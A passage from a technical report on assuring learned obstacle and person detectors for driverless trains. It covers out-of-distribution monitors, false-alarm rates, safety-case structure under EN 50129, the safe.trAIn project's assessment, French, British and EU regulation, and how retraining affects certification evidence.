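That version needed images 1,792 pixels wide. At 640 pixels, its average precision fell to 10.6%. Another version processed images of that smaller size at 75 a second on a small onboard computer, but its average precision was 39.5%. The best compromise is probably 896 pixels, where this second version reached 46.8% at 35 images a second. At that width, though, a person 110 metres away who is nine pixels wide in a 2,000-pixel image would be only four pixels wide, less than a third of a patch. The test does not cover such cases because its obstacles are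 nearby.

### Why a good benchmark score may not carry over

Road benchmarks usually score only the pixels on the road and pavement. On one of them, PixOOD reached an average precision of 87.5%. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole image, the figure fell to 0.2% because the method raised many false alarms on the surroundings. A train's monitor could cover only the track area in the same way, but it would then depend on the learned track detector.

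Many studies report AUROC, a score for how reliably a monitor ranks unusual inputs above normal ones. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey of 68 studies, advises against using it when anomalies are very rare. A monitor that flags 95% of unusual images and 1% of normal ones has a very good AUROC, but if only one image in 100,000 is unusual, the monitor raises over 1,000 false alarms for every genuine one.

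The railway test also has little variety for a set of 1,800 images, because Nesti and colleagues made them by placing six objects in three recorded journeys. A monitor may react to traces of the rendering instead of the object. Meller and colleagues describe a related difficulty on real lines, where some harmless background objects are so rare that a monitor can hardly tell them from unusual obstacles.

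Large models trained on images and text might recognise more of these objects. *RailVQA* (2026) describes one that identified a bicycle lying across a rail after the ordinary detector had reported nothing. However, the model's prompt instructed it to ignore the detector and listed bicycles, rocks and debris as objects the detector often misses. The example shows that the model could find a bicycle when prompted to look for one, but not how often it would find an object the prompt did not mention, or raise a false alarm on an empty track.

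Better methods cannot remove all these errors. If p(x) is the probability density of normal inputs and u(x) that of unknown inputs, every possible monitor satisfies

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ∫ min( p(x), u(x) ) dx

The right-hand side is the overlap between the two distributions. If the overlap is 10% and the train can tolerate practically no false alarms, even the best possible method misses about 10% of the unknown inputs. The 90% detection rate assumed in the benefit calculation would then be the highest achievable.

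In practice, the developer does not know u(x) either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that certain conditions must hold before any algorithm can learn out-of-distribution detection from normal data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. This result helps researchers more than suppliers, who would need to know that amount in advance to show that they have collected enough.

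### What false alarms cost

At ten images a second, a monitor checks 36,000 images an hour. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000 per image and every alarm stops the train, the train will stop falsely about every 2.8 hours. In a year of 5,000 operating hours, that makes 1,800 false stops, compared with one hazardous encounter with a person on the illustrative line. To limit false stops to one a month, the chance of a false alarm would have to be about 1 in 15 million per image. Frequent false stops can also be dangerous, because standing passengers may fall when the train brakes hard, and staff may get used to releasing the train without looking closely.

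The usual remedy is to filter alarms over time. Suppose a much worse monitor raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000, or every 100 seconds. If the errors are independent and the train reacts only to two alarms in a row, it stops wrongly about every 28 hours. Requiring three in a row raises the interval to about 28,000 hours and delays the reaction by only 0.2 seconds.

Real errors are correlated from one image to the next. An odd shadow or a bright puddle may look strange in every image until the train has passed it. If even 1% of the 36 false alarms an hour last several seconds, they pass the three-image filter and the train again stops every 2.8 hours.

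A longer filter removes more false alarms but lengthens the reaction time. Another five seconds of filtering increases the reaction time in the braking calculation from 2 to 7 seconds, which lowers the permitted speed from 55 to 45 km/h for a detection range of 200 metres. Filtering also delays genuine alarms when the monitor detects an object only intermittently. If it detects the object in half the images, it needs an average of 14 images, or 1.4 seconds, to produce three alarms in a row.

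The filter should therefore suit the condition being monitored. A program can average rainfall over a minute, but it has to react within a few images when a camera fails or an unknown object appears on the track. Detecting changes over months, such as growing vegetation, requires comparisons across the whole fleet.

### Slowing down, calling a person or stopping

Slowing down helps when the detector's range is reduced but not lost. At 10 km/h, a train with a reaction time of 2 seconds stops within 11 metres, so it could creep forward without relying on the learned component if a conventional lidar can confirm a clear surface 15 metres ahead. But braking from 40 to 10 km/h takes 12 seconds and 83 metres, so the monitor has to react early enough for the detector still to work over that distance.

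A remote operator is too slow to be the first safeguard. If it takes 20 seconds to connect and understand the scene, a train at 40 km/h travels 220 metres, twice the distance it needs to stop. The train should slow down or stop first, and the operator can then decide whether it may continue. A dirty lens also obscures the operator's view, unless there is another camera. Fog may affect every train in a region at once, so the railway cannot plan staffing on the assumption that calls for help arrive one at a time.

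A standstill is the normal safe state, but in some places stopping creates a new danger. Smoke can fill a tunnel, rescuers may be unable to reach a long bridge, and a train standing on a level crossing blocks ambulances. After a long wait, passengers may open the doors and walk along the track. If a train spends 5% of its time in tunnels, a monitor that stops it every 2.8 hours will stop it in a tunnel about every 56 hours.

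The train's map can mark stretches where the train should not stop just because a monitor reports that the view is unreliable. The train would check its monitors before entering such a stretch and wait outside if any of them raised an alarm. If an alarm came later, the train would continue slowly to the next suitable place to stop. It should still brake for a reported object on the track, so the monitor's output must distinguish a detected object from an unreliable view. The risk analysis has to include the chance of hitting someone while the train continues with a poor view.

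### The integrity of the monitor itself

A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarm, just like a working monitor that has detected no departure. A supplier can expose this fault by regularly feeding the monitor a recorded foggy image or a false sensor reading. If no alarm follows, the train goes to its safe state. These tests do not show whether a monitor that works as designed would miss a new kind of fog.

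The monitor's integrity level depends on how much the safety case relies on it. If the detector misses 0.4% of people inside the ODD and departures add 0.5 percentage points, the total is about 0.9%, and the supplier can meet safe.trAIn's target without claiming any benefit from monitoring. The supplier could then develop the monitor to Basic Integrity, as long as it cannot interfere with the safety function. If the supplier needs the tenfold reduction to stay within the budget, the monitor is part of the safety function and has to meet the corresponding SIL. The low-demand scale of IEC 61508 will rarely apply, because a train may leave its ODD many times in one winter.

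An ODD monitor can meet a SIL by established methods. It consists of sensors and a short program with traceable rules, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors of this kind. It should have its own sensors and processor, so that one fault cannot disable both the monitor and the detector. A model monitor cannot be fully separate, because it reads values from the network it supervises.

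The "not recommended" entry in EN 50716 applies to PixOOD as it does to the person detector. An assessor can check every line of code in the simpler monitors from the runway experiment, but their limits come from training data, and only tests can show whether those limits catch dangerous images.

Testing for known departures is manageable. If a monitor reacts correctly to all 29 independent departures of one kind, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of departures of that kind. Engineers can cover a lens, spray it with water, turn a camera slightly or wait for fog, and nobody has to stand on the track. They need 29 trials for each kind of departure, spread over different places and days.

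No such test exists for inputs that nobody has thought of, because nobody can draw a random sample of them. Zeller and Schnitzer list reliable out-of-distribution detection among what safe.trAIn still lacked. A supplier should therefore set c to 90% only for the kinds of departure it has tested, and to zero for all others. An out-of-distribution monitor can still run as an extra precaution if its false alarms are rare enough, but the safety case should not claim a lower failure probability because of it.

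## Assembling the safety case, obtaining authorisation and controlling changes

A railway supplier has to write a safety case that connects its evidence to the claim that the detector is safe enough, and then convince an independent assessor and a safety authority. The safe.trAIn project drafted a safety case for learned obstacle detection. Its assessors found the approach plausible, but the project could not show that it had controlled four known weaknesses of learned components. A safety case also covers only one version of a neural network, and most of the test evidence no longer applies after retraining.

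### What a railway safety case contains

EN 50129 divides a safety case into six parts. For the person detector, they might contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition of the system | Exact versions of the cameras, computer, software and parameters, and the ODD |
| Quality management report | Evidence that the supplier controlled its work, including how it collected and labelled images |
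| Safety management report | The hazards, the safety requirements derived from them, and the reviews |
| Technical safety report | The argument that the design meets its requirements, with test results, effects of faults and application conditions |
| Related safety cases | Safety cases for equipment the detector relies on, such as the braking system |
| Conclusion | The claim that the detector is acceptably safe if the railway keeps to the application conditions |

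A supplier can write one safety case for the detector as a generic product and reuse it for several types of train. Whoever puts the detector into service on a particular line needs a specific safety case, which shows that the line meets the conditions in the generic one. This step matters more than usual for a learned component, because a detector that works on one line may fail in front of an unfamiliar noise barrier on another.

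Meller and colleagues kept the EN 50129 structure for the whole system. They added material on AI, the results of separate safety cases for the learned components, and a table of the steps needed in each phase of an AI component's life. They expect more uncertainty than in a conventional safety case and describe the evidence as relative rather than absolute. A statistical limit on failures to detect people is an example of such evidence, because it has a known chance of being wrong.

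For the learned components, the project drew its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that breaks a claim down until each piece has evidence:

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The detector misses at most 1% of people on the track |
| Context | Fixes what the claim refers to | The ODD and the definition of an encounter |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller claims support the larger one | Argue from a test, then show that the test applies to the train in service |
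| Sub-goals | State the smaller claims | The detector found everyone in 299 encounters; the encounters resemble those on the line; the installed network is the one tested |
| Solution | Points to evidence | The test report, a comparison of the test plan with recordings from the line, and a checksum of the parameters |

The diagram shows that a perfect test report alone does not support the main claim, because two other sub-goals also need evidence. However, GSN cannot show whether the evidence is strong enough. A test with 30 encounters would look the same in the diagram as one with 299.

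### Two methods for building the argument

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021 by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, derives the claims in the diagram from the component's safety requirements. The supplier first defines the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements allotted to the learned component. It then turns the safety requirements into requirements for machine learning, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it and integrates it into the system. For each of these six stages, AMLAS provides a pattern of claims that the supplier completes with its own evidence.

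safe.trAIn instead started from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are known problems with AI that can make a system less safe. For each one, the supplier works out what the concern means for its application, formulates requirements that have a yes-or-no answer, and plans when to produce the evidence. Zeller and Schnitzer explain how the project expected to deal with each concern:

| Treatment | Concerns |
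|---|---|
| Measurements on the data or the network | Biased data, inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data, unsuitable division of the data, over- or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
| Documents, reviews and established processes | Specification of the ODD, performance requirements, development records, information for users, choice of data sources, understanding of the data, design of the model, integration |
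| Tests on the target hardware or in the field | Hardware problems, problems with operational data |
| No successful demonstration | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

Suitable methods therefore exist for 17 of the 22 concerns, but their existence is not evidence that a finished train has passed the corresponding checks. For problems with operational data, for example, Zeller and Schnitzer suggest tests on dedicated tracks or shadow operation, and the prototype never entered normal service.

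Zeller and Schnitzer object that AMLAS is too generic because it assumes nothing about the particular weaknesses of AI. They also cite a case study by Markus Borg and colleagues, who used AMLAS for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. Although the system's ODD was very narrow, the safety argument became huge, and it was still unclear whether it was complete. A list of concerns doesn't settle whether an argument is complete either, as Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge when they advise suppliers to add any concerns that their own application reveals.

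Addressing the concerns on the list also does not ensure that a detector meets its safety requirements, which are the starting point in AMLAS. A detector could have accurate labels, representative data and a well-documented design, and still miss 3% of people. The list helps to show that the supplier worked carefully and that its test results are trustworthy, but only the tests can establish a PFD of 1%. It is therefore best to put the permitted miss rate at the top of the argument, as AMLAS would, and use the concerns to look for flaws in the supporting evidence. safe.trAIn partly did this, because its development process for learned components builds on AMLAS.

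### From a concern to evidence: inaccurate labels

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* works through the concern about labels for safe.trAIn's track detector. An annotator who marks only the metal rails and another who marks the whole track bed would teach the network different things. The paper divides the concern into three goals with five requirements:

| Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
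| A labelling process ensures accurate labels | The process follows quality guidelines | The guidelines and records of their use |
| | Annotators know the guidelines | Results of a knowledge test |
| The supplier has checked the labels and their effect on the network | An inspector reviews more than x% of the labels | A review report |
| | Label errors change the network's performance by at most ε | A comparison of two trained copies |
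| The supplier finds and resolves inaccurate labels automatically | Annotators correct or remove every image whose estimated label quality is below v | The program's results and a record of the corrections |

To compare the copy trained on accurate labels with the copy trained on altered ones, developers measure how well each copy's track area overlaps with the correct area:

|overlap with accurate labels − overlap with inaccurate labels| ≤ ε

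If the average overlaps are 0.94 and 0.91, the difference is 0.03, so the network passes if the experts have set ε at 0.05 and fails if they have set it at 0.02. Either result covers only the kinds of label error the developers introduced, and applies to the network on the train only if they trained that network in the same way.

The automatic check uses confident learning, in which another model predicts the labels and a program looks for suspicious disagreements between its predictions and the annotators' labels. If this model and the annotators both miss the same people in deep shadow, the program finds no disagreement.

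The requirement to review x% of the labels has a more basic flaw, because it measures effort instead of accuracy. Suppose an inspector reviews 20% of the labels, finds that one in ten is wrong, and corrects those. This meets a requirement to review 15%, but about 8% of all the labels are still wrong. A limit on the remaining errors would be better. For example, if an inspector finds no errors in a new random sample of 299 labels, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% are wrong.

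### Why the thresholds rested on expert judgement

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* leaves x, ε and v open, and recommends that experts in AI, safety and railways set such values together. The experts cannot calculate most of them from the 1% target, because the same score can have very different consequences. If the overlap is 0.03 lower, the network may be drawing the track slightly too narrow everywhere, which may be harmless. It may also be losing the track beyond a set of points, so that the system judges a person on the train's route to be outside the danger area. Zeller and Schnitzer likewise write that it may not be possible to determine clearly how a concern affects the safety of the whole system.

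Some requirements have no number. For example, the paper suggests that a set number of independent experts should approve the reasons for the model's design. It also leaves deliberate attacks on the images out of the robustness tests, because the system's risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely. An assessor can accept this exclusion for one regional train but reject it for a fleet that vandals know well.

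Expert judgement is a weak basis for a threshold if the experts set it after seeing the results, since they will be tempted to choose one that the network meets. The paper requires them to set the values beforehand. It also warns that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, so the experts should discuss what the results mean for the system and record their reasons.

A supplier can calculate how complete the labels in the test data must be. It might decide, for example, that missing labels may hide at most 0.1 percentage points of the detector's miss rate. In staged encounters, the test plan records where each person or dummy stood, so the supplier can check the labels against it. If the labels include all of 2,995 randomly selected appearances from such plans, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that annotators overlook at most 0.1% of appearances. Labels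 in the training data need less precision, because a test with accurate labels can reveal the damage their errors do to the network. No later step reveals errors in the test labels, so the supplier should check those most strictly.

### safe.trAIn's argument and its assessment

Meller and colleagues base the safety case on five lines of argument: a suitable development process, dissimilar redundant detectors, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in service. They intend each to compensate for weaknesses in the others.

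Understanding the system's behaviour means showing that it gives the right answer for the right reasons. The project considers a complete explanation from camera to brake unrealistic, so it looks for explanations of individual components. One tool is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. A program keeps the parts whose influence exceeds a threshold and measures how well they overlap with the labelled object. If the network reports a person because of a nearby platform sign, the overlap is small.

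This helps developers find mistakes, but it is weak evidence about whether the network misses people. If the network has learned to recognise orange jackets instead of people, the overlap is still large because the jacket is on the person. A better test would change only the jacket's colour and check whether the network still finds the person.

The project also carried out failure mode and effects analyses, which identify how a part can fail and what would follow. At component level, it produced example analyses for the camera, two stages of sensor fusion and the track detector. It generated validation reports automatically for the track detector and one stage of fusion. Neither set of components includes a person detector, although finding people was the project's first use case.

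Assessors from the TÜV organisations, German companies that inspect and certify technical systems, then reviewed the safety case concept. Because the detector was only a prototype, they examined how the project had shown that its AI functions were suitable, or how a later project should show it. They found the validation methods and the overall procedure plausible and traceable, within the limits of the prototype stage. Meller and colleagues regard the result as a framework for a future assessment under EN 50129. Their account of the assessment includes no measured recall, so it does not show that the detector met the required 99%.

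TÜV Nord, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland were also partners in the project. Their involvement is reasonable in research, where developers need to hear early what an assessor would object to, but a real approval needs assessors who did not help develop the argument. The support for the project's SIL 2 target also lacks independence. Meller and colleagues cite the ATO-Risk study as confirmation of the target, but they report that Siemens Mobility led that study, with TÜV Rheinland as a partner.

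### The concerns that remained open

Zeller and Schnitzer name four concerns for which the project could not demonstrate sufficient control. One is the gap between synthetic and real images. The others are these:

- Corner cases are rare or difficult situations within the ODD. A supplier needs a method to find them and must then show that the network performs well enough in them. It also needs reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes in service.
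- Uncertainty can come from an ambiguous image, from a network that has seen too few similar examples, or from operation in an unfamiliar domain. A supplier has to reduce each of these during development and monitor them in service, which the project did not address.
- Data drift is a gradual change in the images that the network receives. Methods exist to detect such changes and a resulting loss of performance, but the project had not applied them to its train.

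These gaps weaken the claim that the five lines of argument compensate for each other. Unfamiliar corner cases and synthetic images make the test results less reliable, and monitoring cannot compensate for this while uncertainty and drift remain unresolved. A good development process and plausible explanations do not provide a miss rate. Redundancy could reduce the miss rate, but the supplier has to test how often the detectors fail together.

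Concept drift occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes. The project considered it irrelevant because people will not evolve during the life of a train. That is convincing for detecting people, but less so for large obstacles, because the operator decides which objects require a reaction. If the operator later decides that another object requires one, the correct reaction to the same image changes.

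### From the assessor to the safety authority

Under Regulation 402/2013, the company that wants to introduce or change a system carries out the risk assessment. An independent assessment body examines how the company did this and whether the results are adequate, and writes a safety assessment report. On this basis, the company declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards. A national safety authority, not the assessment body, authorises the train, or the EU Agency for Railways does so if the train will run in several member states.

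EPSF, the French authority, authorises a whole vehicle or fixed installation, and no authority authorises a learned component separately. The applicant must show that introducing the vehicle or installation does not lower the safety of the railway. In October 2023, when French rules contained no requirements for machine learning, EPSF published a note setting out three conditions for a subsystem that contains a learned component. EPSF describes these conditions as its initial thinking.

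The subsystem must be certifiable, so the applicant must demonstrate the accuracy of each output and have a process for monitoring whether that accuracy lasts. The onboard computer must have the same hardware configuration as the one used for validation tests, though developers may use different hardware for training.

The component's behaviour must also be reproducible after an accident, so EPSF demands frozen parameters and recorded inputs. EPSF asks whether freezing the parameters is enough. The supplier should also freeze the software and hardware settings, because different settings can round numbers differently.

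Recording uncompressed images from a camera with two million pixels, three bytes per pixel and ten images a second takes 216 gigabytes an hour. If the recorder uses lossy compression, the network may give a different output when the images are replayed. The supplier could avoid this by running the network on the same compressed images that the recorder stores, provided the supplier also tests the network on such images.

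The subsystem must also be auditable, which means that people have the skills and tools to question its output. Specialist accident investigators have time to bring in outside experts. The people who respond immediately have much less time, but they must decide whether the network might be at fault and whether to suspend every other train that uses the same subsystem. Where a network advises a person during operation, that person needs an independent way to check its output on the spot.

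EPSF attaches 16 open questions to its requirements. One is how many tests are statistically sufficient, which a supplier can answer for a specified miss rate and type of encounter. Another is how to show that the training data represent real operation, which still has no generally accepted answer.

### Britain's plan to use the existing rules

Britain's safety regulator also wants to apply existing rules. In the Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), it describes its role as ensuring that regulated companies use AI transparently and auditably, without regulating AI itself. The plan, which three government ministers had requested, contains six actions:

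| Action | Due |
|---|---|
| Publish a Digital Safety Strategy and an accompanying chapter on strategic risks | July to September 2026 |
| Use AI to analyse the regulator's own monitoring and passenger data | July to September 2026 |
| Update guidance on how safety law and the common risk assessment method apply to digital technology, including AI | October to December 2026 |
| Examine barriers to publishing data, and where anonymised or synthetic data could help | October to December 2026 |
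| Report on the use of AI in the authorisation process | January to March 2027 |
| Report on whether methods such as regulatory sandboxes could help | January to March 2027 |

In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Office of Rail and Road promised the two digital safety documents by the end of September. They were to explain that railway companies must manage digital risks, including those from AI, within their ordinary safety management systems, and to call for closer cooperation between manufacturers and railway companies. Such cooperation matters for a learned component because the supplier knows how it trained the network, but the operator sees how conditions on the line change.

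The plan gives a supplier little help with the hardest questions about a person detector, because it sets no acceptable miss rate or test method. Its examples of trial projects are asset management, timetable generation and network operations, none of which requires detecting people on the track. The report on authorisation will cover applicants' and assessment bodies' use of AI to produce or check evidence, which is separate from authorising a train that contains AI.

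### What the EU AI Act requires of railway suppliers

Meller and colleagues call the EU AI Act highly relevant and write that its requirements must be applied directly in developing and approving such systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 affects main-line railways less directly. An AI system can count as high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU directive on railway interoperability and needs third-party assessment. But because the Act lists that directive in Section B of Annex I, Article 2(2) excludes the system from most of the Act, including the duties that apply directly to providers of other high-risk systems.

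The Act's requirements for high-risk AI are supposed to apply to suppliers through railway law. Article 106 amends the interoperability directive so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it adopts certain new railway rules on AI safety components. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Until such rules exist, a supplier of a person detector must satisfy existing railway law and standards.

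An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Suppliers should check the current consolidated text for any change to the railway provisions. The delay does little to reduce suppliers' obligations, because the duties under railway law still apply. Preparing the evidence the Act describes would still be sensible, since future railway rules may require it and a good safety case needs most of it anyway.

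### When the railway changes around a frozen network

The images a network receives change after authorisation, even if its parameters are frozen. EPSF's examples are ageing sensors, a different tint in the windscreen in front of a camera, and a new design of signal gantry. EPSF therefore expects applicants to explain how they will check that the training remains valid, and asks whether certification needs periodic review.

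Accidents would reveal such changes too late. Suppose a fleet of 100 trains has 100 hazardous encounters a year, and drift raises the miss rate from 0.5% to 2%. The average number of people missed would rise from one every two years to two a year. Each miss could kill someone, and the operator might need several years to distinguish the increase from bad luck.

More frequent measurements would show some changes sooner. The operator could place a dummy 110 metres from the depot exit and record the confidence score that each train's detector gives it every day. A gradual decline in the score on one train would suggest a dirty or ageing camera, while a decline across the fleet after a maintenance campaign might be due to new windscreens. This test would not detect changes in the clothing or habits of people on the line, so the operator would also have to review recordings from trains in service.

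Some changes are predictable. A train may run for 30 years, but a manufacturer is unlikely to supply the same camera for that long. A supplier should keep spare cameras and plan from the start how it will test a replacement.

### What a new version invalidates

Engineers can often limit the consequences of a change in conventional software. They trace which requirements and components it affects, then repeat the tests for those parts and some general tests. Retraining can change every parameter, so a supplier that adds images of people in front of noise barriers cannot assume that the network still finds people in tunnels. The evidence therefore needs different treatment:

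| Evidence | After retraining | After fitting a new type of camera |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters without a missed person | Repeat | Repeat |
| Joint misses of redundant detectors | Repeat | Repeat |
| Proofs about the network | Repeat | Repeat for images from the new camera |
| Checks of existing labels | Keep | Keep |
| Match between data and operating conditions | Keep, but check new images | Check whether the old images still represent what the network receives |
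| Tests of a monitor that reads the network's internal values | Repeat | Repeat |
| Tests of a separate visibility sensor | Keep | Keep |
| Required detection distance | Keep if the reaction time is the same | Keep if the reaction time is the same |

safe.trAIn built a software pipeline to regenerate much of this evidence. When developers change the model or the data, the pipeline loads the test data, runs the detection system in the virtual test field and calculates the metrics. It then sends the results to a tool that compares them with the thresholds and updates the affected parts of the safety case. Meller and colleagues report that they could keep the safety analyses and test results consistent after a change to the model. This prevents a common mistake in which a safety case refers to results from an earlier version.

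An automated pipeline still needs people. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that a pipeline cannot create reviews automatically, and that experts must interpret some of the metrics. The pipeline also cannot stage new encounters on real track.

Repeating the same test also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a supplier tries ten versions of a detector, each of which misses exactly 1% of people. Each version has a 5% chance of passing a test with 299 encounters. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. If one passes, the supplier would release it with evidence that looks valid.

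An assessor could prevent this by keeping a collection of recorded encounters secret and telling the developers only whether a version passed. To allow ten attempts with a total risk of 5%, each attempt may have a risk of 0.5%. This requires 528 encounters without a miss:

n ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.99)

Once a version passes or the developers learn which encounters it failed, the assessor needs new recordings for later versions. Existing recordings also become unsuitable when the supplier changes the camera.

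### When a change is significant

New evidence does not by itself permit the supplier to install a new version. The company proposing the change must first decide whether it affects safety. If it does, Regulation 402/2013 requires the company to judge whether the change is significant, using six criteria. For a retrained person detector, the answers might be as follows:

| Criterion | Answer for a retrained person detector |
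|---|---|
| Consequence of failure, taking outside safety barriers into account | A person may die, and ATP cannot prevent it |
| Novelty for the railway sector or the company | High until the company has experience with retraining |
| Complexity | High, because any parameter may change |
| Ability to monitor the change and intervene | Limited, because dangerous encounters are rare |
| Ability to return to the old system | Good, if the operator keeps the previous version |
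| Combined effect with recent changes judged not significant | Grows with repeated small updates |

The regulation gives no scores or weights, so the company decides by expert judgement and documents its reasons. The ability to return to the old version is the only clear reason to classify retraining as not significant, and reloading that version does not help a person the new one has already failed to detect. A company should therefore normally treat retraining as significant, which requires the full risk management process and an independent assessment. If it judges the change not significant, it must still manage the risk and keep records to support its decision.

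Under the interoperability directive, the train needs a new authorisation if the change may adversely affect its overall safety. A supplier can argue that a better detector improves safety, but a higher average recall does not prove this. Suppose people on a line are in shadow in 10% of encounters, and retraining lowers the miss rate there from 5% to 1% but raises it elsewhere from 0.2% to 0.4%. The overall miss rate falls from 0.68% to 0.46%, but the detector is now twice as likely to miss people outside shadow. The authority may accept this trade-off, but the supplier has to report both rates so that the authority can decide.

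Assessment and authorisation can take much longer than retraining, which limits the benefit of a fast pipeline. A supplier could agree in advance with its assessor which tests a routine update must pass and which changes always need a full review. It could also combine improvements into one release a year. If an urgent fault appears between releases, the operator can lower the speed or exclude the affected route while the supplier prepares a new version, since these restrictions do not require changes to the neural network.
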